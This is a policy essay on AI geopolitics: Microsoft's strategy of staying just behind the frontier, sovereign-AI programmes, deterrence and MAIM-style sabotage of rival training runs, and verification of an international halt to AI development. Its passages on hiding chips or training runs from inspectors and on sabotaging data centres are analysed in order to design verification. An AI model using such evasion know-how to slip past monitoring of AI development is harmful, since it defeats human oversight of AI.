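Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman, made the best-known case for following the frontier in April 2025. OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* reports that he told CNBC Microsoft wanted to play "a very tight second", with models three to six months behind the frontier. He said that letting others go first was cheaper and would let Microsoft concentrate on particular uses. Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models* adds that he thought building the best model first would needlessly duplicate work. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer and could already use its models.

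Suleyman still held this view a year later. In *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI* (Albergotti, 2026), he said there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", because Microsoft could use preview versions of the world's best models. Albergotti thought this contained "a generous serving of cope" and suspected that Suleyman would rather lead.

Microsoft then moved closer to the frontier. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a revised agreement had left the company free to compete directly with OpenAI. Its earlier contract, as well as thrift, may therefore explain some of its earlier restraint. That same month Microsoft presented its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, which *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (Tech Times, 2026) calls a hedge against dependence.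 In August the leader of its superintelligence team described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

In October Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had built a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). He was comparing Microsoft's base model with the one behind GPT-5.6, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. Base models have been through only the first and most general stage of training, so his claim did not show that Microsoft's finished products were better than OpenAI's, but Microsoft no longer seemed content to stay a few months behind.

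Microsoft probably never meant its lag to deter OpenAI from anything. It had invested billions in OpenAI so that OpenAI would build better models, and it did not promise to stay behind in return for some favour. A firm also launches a competing product when it expects to profit, whether or not its rival has behaved well.

Microsoft's latency gives it bargaining power over price. Suppose OpenAI's model is worth $10 per unit of work to Microsoft, and a slightly weaker model of its own would be worth $8 and cost $3 to run. Microsoft gains $5 by using its own, so it will pay OpenAI at most $5, when it might otherwise have paid up to $10. Even an unfinished Microsoft model can hold the price down if OpenAI expects it soon. But Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, so it loses some of what it saves. And if Microsoft wants to be self-sufficient anyway, OpenAI has less reason to offer it a low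 price, much as nobody pays a state to give up a bomb it will build regardless.

Few other firms have declared such a strategy so openly. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places both below the frontier, based on estimates of the computing power they have used. These estimates don't show that either firm chose to stay below the frontier.

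### National programmes

The same study uses the term "middle powers" for the most advanced economies other than the United States and China, the two countries that develop frontier models. Those two control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Many other governments now pay for "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI that a country controls itself. The table's last column gives the apparent aims of some of the larger programmes, judged by their purchases.

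| Country | Programme by mid-2026 | What others still control | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested since early 2024; its own Falcon models; a planned five-gigawatt campus | US chips and export conditions | A place near the frontier, as a US partner |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned; Arabic-language models | US technology and rules | A new industry, as a US partner |
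| European Union | A €200 billion target; four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips | Less dependence |
| India | Models in Indian languages for health and education | Foreign capital and chips | Useful services |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and computing power | Global supply chains | A fallback |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 | American frontier models | A fallback, testing and skills |

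None of these programmes looks like an attempt to deter another country from developing AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think no state outside the United States and China is credibly on its way to independent frontier capability. Even the European sites would each have less than a fifth of the roughly 550,000 chips in Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. About 70 per cent of the national projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so many of them replace one kind of dependence on the United States with another.

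Woodward and Rogoyski advise middle powers not to chase the frontier. They suggest storing the weights of open models domestically, with enough chips to run them, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also suggest that governments pool computing power with their neighbours and negotiate guaranteed access to the best models. These steps would insure against a repeat of June 2026. They might also deter some attacks by denial, since a country that can use good AI to find and repair weaknesses in its networks is harder to hack. But models well behind the frontier could do much of that work, so this deterrent effect is a reason to have decent AI rather than to be close to the best.

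### Who would be deterred from what?

A latent AI power could in principle copy each of the three latent nuclear threats. It could warn others that it will race if they do, threaten to catch up during a conflict and strike back, or let them suspect that it already has a frontier system.

The threat "if you race, we will" is meant to deter anyone considering a race. The leading American and Chinese companies already compete with each other, so another competitor starting years behind would hardly change their plans. The threat would have more force coming from a state that could catch up, and it would matter most if the leaders had agreed to halt.

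A state's promise to hold back if others do is also hard to believe, because the state gains so much from better AI in peacetime. Outsiders would struggle to check the promise, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military and civilian uses of AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

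A version aimed at a supplier seems more realistic. A middle power can warn the United States that if it cuts off access to its models, customers will build their own or turn to China. Satellite navigation offers a precedent. Washington kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars.

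*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, likewise predicts that governments will use access to AI as leverage and that more nations will seek control of their own. Yet the prospect of losing customers did not stop the order of June 2026. Foreign access to Fable returned within three weeks. By then, the French president had warned that Europe could not build on models that might vanish overnight, and Anthropic had tightened the model's safeguards. It is hard to say which mattered more.

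A state with superior AI might use it to cripple another state's networks or force concessions from it. The weaker state could try to deter this by threatening to obtain comparable AI and retaliate later. To carry out the threat, it would have to keep its data centres and power supply working in the meantime, and its new AI would have to be good enough to hurt a stronger opponent.

Uncertainty about a state's AI capabilities might deter its rivals, because outsiders cannot judge an unreleased model. But only a few states could plausibly be hiding a frontier model. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. At the same efficiency, a training run that takes such a cluster three months would take Isambard between six and nine years, so nobody will suspect Britain of having secretly trained a frontier model on it.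 China or the United States could create doubt, particularly if developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites.

Doubt about how far a state has got with AI might provoke an attack instead of preventing one, as doubt about Iraq's weapons may have done. Sarah Kreps, who wrote a chapter of the 2025 volume, thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. In another chapter, Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A leader who wrongly thinks that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may strike.

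### Late bombs and late AI

A state that gets the bomb late can still punish a much stronger enemy, because its bombs do not have to be better than the enemy's. James Fearon, who also contributed to the volume, uses North Korea as an example. Its population is 7 per cent of that of the United States and its economy is tiny. But it could strike cities without first defeating an army, so it is fairly safe from invasion even though the United States has more warheads.

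AI is mostly different, because what it can do to an opponent depends on the opponent's own capabilities. If a lagging model finds a weakness in a rival's network, the rival's better model may already have found and fixed it. A joint British and American test in July 2026 gives some idea of how much a small lag can matter. Kimi K3, then perhaps the best open model, completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. On a harder exercise with 41 recent flaws in browser software, the best closed models gained full control about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. Its lag was moderate on ordinary tasks and very large on the hardest ones, and the hardest tasks would matter most in a retaliatory attack on a well-defended rival.

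One exception involves biological and chemical weapons, which Fearon worries advanced AI will help small groups make. If AI that lagged behind the frontier helped a state make them, the state might be able to do terrible harm without matching its rival's AI. The deterrent would then be the weapons themselves, and AI would be a quicker way to get them.

The gap may also grow, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the useful work a country's AI can do doubles at a steady rate. The table shows how many times more work the leader's AI can do than the follower's.

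| Time to double | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

A follower six months behind is a serious competitor when AI improves slowly, but it could not compete if AI took over AI research and doubled its capability every month. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such "recursion" could let a country only months ahead leave its rivals far behind. If they are right, a latent power would have to catch up before recursion began.

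The opposite view is that AI spreads too fast for this to happen. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and think it could very likely steal American model weights if it wanted to. A thief would catch up at once, whatever the doubling time, but would still need chips to run the stolen model. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers.

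A lead in AI also takes time to turn into power. Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms still needs factories to build the drones and an army that has learned to use them. Michael Mazarr, who wrote about virtual nuclear arsenals in the 1990s and now works at RAND, argues along similar lines in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects progress to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance.

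RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views of an early AI lead and observes that people often defend them with little more than intuition. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, and only the speed is in doubt. In the second, the leader uses its AI to make its position permanent. If the first view is right, AI latency is valuable, though more for prosperity and defence than as a threat. If the leader can entrench its position, a promise to catch up later will deter nobody. Whether AI research can speed itself up enough to allow this, without running short of chips and power, matters more here than any lesson from nuclear history.

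### Sabotage, which does not require catching up

A state that cannot catch up may still be able to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country about to build superintelligence endangers its rivals either way, because it could keep control and dominate them or lose control and put everyone at risk. The paper predicts that rivals will therefore sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks or bombing data centres. On this argument, a country that expects sabotage will not try to race ahead.

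The usual danger of nuclear hedging is that states with nuclear weapons will attack the hedger, as Israel and the United States attacked Iran before it could build one. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the country that is behind attacks the leader instead. It needs hackers, spies or missiles, but not good AI, so its threat does not weaken as the AI gap grows, at least until the leader's AI can defend against it.

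Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would work like nuclear deterrence. An incoming missile is unmistakable, and governments know roughly how to respond, but AI improves gradually, and a rival may not be able to tell which improvement calls for a response. Sabotage might also fail, since the leader can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. The leader can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which in their reading left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

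Mazarr also thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, or know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. In his view, each would watch the other with near paranoia, in what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear peace rested on both sides being able to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on both being ready to strike first.

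A defender of the paper replied below Wildeford and Delaney's article that governments could agree on a clear line forbidding thousands of AI systems from doing AI research with no people involved. The defender argued that such a project would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. That line is better than a vague notion of superintelligence, but a company could approach it by replacing its researchers a few at a time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, examined in *Refining MAIM* (2025) what would have to change before MAIM could meet the conditions for deterrence.

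If Fearon's argument about North Korea is right, a nuclear-armed country remains safe from conquest however good its rival's AI becomes, so it also has less reason to risk a war by bombing data centres to sabotage that AI. Fearon doubts that AI could find and destroy a well-hidden arsenal, partly because nobody could test such a complicated attack beforehand. His argument applies to China and Russia, but not to countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, which are also the least able to sabotage a superpower's AI.

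Supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay vulnerable, and might even have rivals agree to concentrate their chips in a few places. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to protect and disperse their data centres in case either breaks that promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, over trying to win or slow the race.

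Volpe and Fuhrmann disagreed in much the same way about whether a hedger should leave its nuclear plants exposed. For AI, resilience seems safer because it still helps if governments misjudge how close a rival is, whereas a threat of sabotage is most dangerous then. But resilience would also make it harder to stop a project that really was about to go wrong.

A few middle powers could threaten to cut off the supply of advanced chips or the machines that make them, which would be quicker than catching up and less violent than sabotage. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the dominant manufacturer of the chips themselves. Either government could stop supplies at once, as Iran did with oil in the Strait of Hormuz. But data centres that already had their chips would keep running. The Netherlands and Taiwan also rely on the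 United States for protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw, as it did with South Korea in 1975.

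## Racing to resume after an agreed halt to AI development

Under the main proposals for an agreed halt to AI development, the parties would stop at some level of capability but keep their chips, their researchers and their knowledge. Data centres that already have their chips would keep running. This is the closest AI counterpart to Schell's disarmed world, although the parties would give up less, because they could still use their existing models. Each side would also gain the other's restraint, which it does not have today, and would lose it by breaking the halt.

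### Two plans for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a complete treaty. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the parties would stop somewhat behind the frontier of 2025. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because such research has been cutting the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

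Owners would keep their chips and could still run old models. But within 120 days, governments would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of computing power, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other countries could respond to violations with closer monitoring, then sanctions, and as a last resort cyberattacks or military strikes on the violator's data centres. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

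The draft's provision for surprise inspections of suspected sites looks weak. The United States and China would both have to consent to each one, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, recommends that governments follow a different plan, called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its chips, inspectors count them, and companies train models only in audited data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, explain that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. The equipment for these checks would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent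 to the cost of a new data centre.

Plan A's pause would begin with far more capable models than MIRI's, and probably far more chips. Both would make it quicker to restart.

### How the stock of chips sets the warning time

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train, a thousand times MIRI's limit. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second, of which perhaps 4 × 10^14 are useful in practice. With *N* chips, the run takes

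10^27 / (4 × 10^14 × *N*) seconds.

That is about 289 days on 100,000 chips and 29 days on a million. The table's last column shows how long it would take to reach the same ability after two more years of research, if better methods kept cutting the number of operations needed by two-thirds each year.

| Chips | Run of 10^27 operations | Same ability after two years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 322 days |
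| 100,000 | 289 days | 32 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 3 days |

The run would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations after about seven hours on 100,000 chips. Inspectors who could see what the chips were doing would therefore have nearly all of the 289 days to respond. If the inspectors found out only on day 200, other governments would have 89 days left. A million chips would finish the run within a month, before many governments had agreed on what they had seen.

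A million chips would work less than ten times as fast as 100,000, because chips in a very large cluster spend more time waiting for one another. The developer would also need time to test and refine the model. But a country planning to cheat could prepare its data and code in advance, much as a country planning to rearm could hide finished parts.

Some proposals limit speed as well as size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which set a maximum speed for a cluster. At a limit of 10^20 operations a second, a training run of 10^27 operations takes at least 116 days, and at 10^19 it takes more than three years. A speed limit therefore sets the warning time directly, provided that nobody secretly links clusters.

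### What inspectors could see

These warning times assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They think most of the rest could be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state was actively hiding it.

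In the example, the largest such site would need 289 days and the smallest nearly eight years. Hidden chips are a fairly slow danger if methods do not improve. After two more years of research, the sites would need between about a month and a year. The ban on research may therefore matter more than finding every hidden chip, but it is harder to enforce because a few people can work on a new method with ordinary computers. Scattering the chips would not help a cheater much at present. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful training run on dispersed machines at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

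Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as a separate task. A warhead factory that has stopped work is visibly idle, but a data centre under a halt would still be busy running old models, and training a new one would look much the same from outside. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors can check how much uranium enters and leaves each other's plants, but a training run leaves no material to weigh. Inspectors would need to measure power and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. Such access could also expose secrets, a trade-off that *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists among the obstacles.

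New chips are easier to track than equipment for making a bomb. Inspectors would mainly have to watch ASML, TSMC and the three companies that make the chips' specialized memory. Centrifuge parts, by contrast, generally have suppliers in the West, Russia and China.

Choussat and Khoja argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that governments need not wait for better technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Such access would make it hard for a known company to cheat, but would do much less to expose a secret government laboratory.

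### When a threat to restart is believable

A country that keeps its AI chips can deter others from cheating if it would respond by using the chips to restart its own programme. This threat would be easier to carry out than a threat to rebuild warheads, because the country's staff and data centres would have been running AI models every day. Skills in training new models might still fade during a halt of several decades.

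Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a halt between a leader and a follower. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that waits while the other races gets 0.6. If a cheat is caught in time, its victim restarts and both end up in the race. Cheating therefore does not pay if the chance of being caught is at least

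(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

Inspectors could deter cheating even if they would miss most of it, but a country that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

In this example, the victim restarts because it values a race at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. That choice depends on how dangerous it thinks a race is. In Gan's formula, restarting wins back a share of control worth 1.2 but adds 0.8 in development costs and risk of catastrophe. If the victim valued its survival more than three times as highly as Gan assumes, it would do better to wait, and its threat to restart would not be believable.

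Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, so racing in response to another country's race would make no sense. Their proposed treaty relies on sanctions and force instead. It lets the parties keep their chips mainly because existing AI is useful and because being allowed to own chips gives other countries a reason to join.

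Retained chips could also start a race. Gan finds that mutual racing remains a possible outcome even when both countries would prefer to hold back, as in the game between disarmed nuclear powers. The temptation to cheat grows over time. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the halt, although nobody may use it to train better models. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped if it cheats at the beginning, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 if it cheats after two. By month 19, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until nearly month 32.

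Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not an estimate, so they aren't a forecast of how long a halt would last, but their direction seems right. In the training example, a stock of 100,000 chips that doubled every six months would reach 1.6 million in two years, cutting the warning time from 289 days to 18. MIRI's draft allows for this by letting the United States and China limit how many chips the world makes each year.

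More equal computing power would make the problem worse. If Gan's follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### The jump when a halt ends

Rebuilding a nuclear arsenal would give a country roughly the weapons it had before, but resuming AI development could take it well beyond its old models, because it could use all the chips it had accumulated during the halt. Writers on AI call this an overhang. If computing power doubled every six months, it would grow about 1,000-fold during a five-year pause like Plan A's. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect less growth, because the largest data centres now take years to build.

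It is unclear whether developers would use all the accumulated computing power at once. *Cruxes for overhang* predicts that progress would fall somewhere between resuming at its old rate and fully catching up with where it would have been without the pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none. This is mildly reassuring, but few technologies have been halted by agreement while their main input kept getting cheaper. The parties could avoid much of any sudden jump in progress by raising the limit in small steps.

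*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also points out that if the limits have a fixed end date, developers can spend the last months preparing to race. MIRI's treaty has no end date, and the parties would lift its restrictions only when they judged that they could build superintelligence safely. Developers would then have no set date to prepare for, but a government that doubted the restrictions would ever be lifted might be more inclined to cheat.

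### Stolen models and short leads

Theft could remove the delay that a halt depends on. A follower that stole the leader's model weights would not need Gan's 12 months to catch up. Theft might also help the honest side, which could steal the cheater's new model and end its monopoly. The honest side would need enough chips to run the stolen model, which is a reason to keep some.

How much a short lead would matter is also unclear. Gan assumes that a follower wins by overtaking the level at which the leader stopped. But in his model, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a 36-month pause, the leader still reaches the highest level first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's advantage would then be temporary, but it could still be decisive if the follower used the time to cripple the leader's data centres, much as Schelling feared that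 the first country to rearm would bomb its rivals' nuclear plants.

### Keeping the chips or dismantling them

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty may leave too little warning. They write that if the parties instead dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. But they think that inspectors can monitor chips well enough, and that the longer warning is not clearly worth the loss of useful AI. Keeping the chips would also let the parties abandon the treaty and try to build superintelligence first if a secret project elsewhere came close to it, though Scher and colleagues regard that as a very dangerous choice.

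*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay, takes as its model the 2015 nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. It argues that an AI halt should aim for two or three years of warning, because progress in AI is harder to predict and a supposed three years might turn out to be one. Governments could lengthen the warning by allowing fewer chips or by destroying the most capable models. The essay proposes deleting at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and version 5.1 of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Deletion would have a limited effect, because anyone could start again from the best openly published models, which the essay estimates are six to eight months behind.

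How much warning the parties gained would depend on what they dismantled. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Dismantling data centres but storing the chips might therefore gain the parties only months. To gain years, they would also have to destroy chips and close factories.

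Dismantling would also make hidden chips more important. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips is about half a per cent of today's world stock, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with Plan A's open projects. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the same cluster would be the most powerful in the world, just as a few hidden bombs would matter most if no others existed.

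Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does. As a compromise, inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables, which would let the chips run old models but not train new ones. A country that cheated would first have to rewire its data centres, and inspectors might notice. But an honest country would need just as long to restart, so the compromise suits governments that fear the technology more than each other. A government that mainly fears its rival would want to be able to restart quickly, which would give the rival reason for alarm.

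### What governments had said by late 2026

Neither the United States nor China had publicly accepted a limit on AI development. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This objection to pausing alone does not rule out an agreement that China verifiably kept, though he showed no sign of wanting one.

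Later that month the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which mention exchanging views on risks and benefits but set no limits on development. When they met in Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work. In any case, a promise about military decisions would not restrict the training of more capable models.

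Outside government, people disagree about what the talks should attempt. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US and China to use their dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would limit the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical advice. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) also favours a modest approach, which it calls "AI safety in parallel".

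*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, raises the possibility of the United States stopping first and using its lead to negotiate. That would answer Bessent's objection only if the lead lasted long enough. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, which would leave very little time to negotiate a treaty and get inspectors into the data centres.
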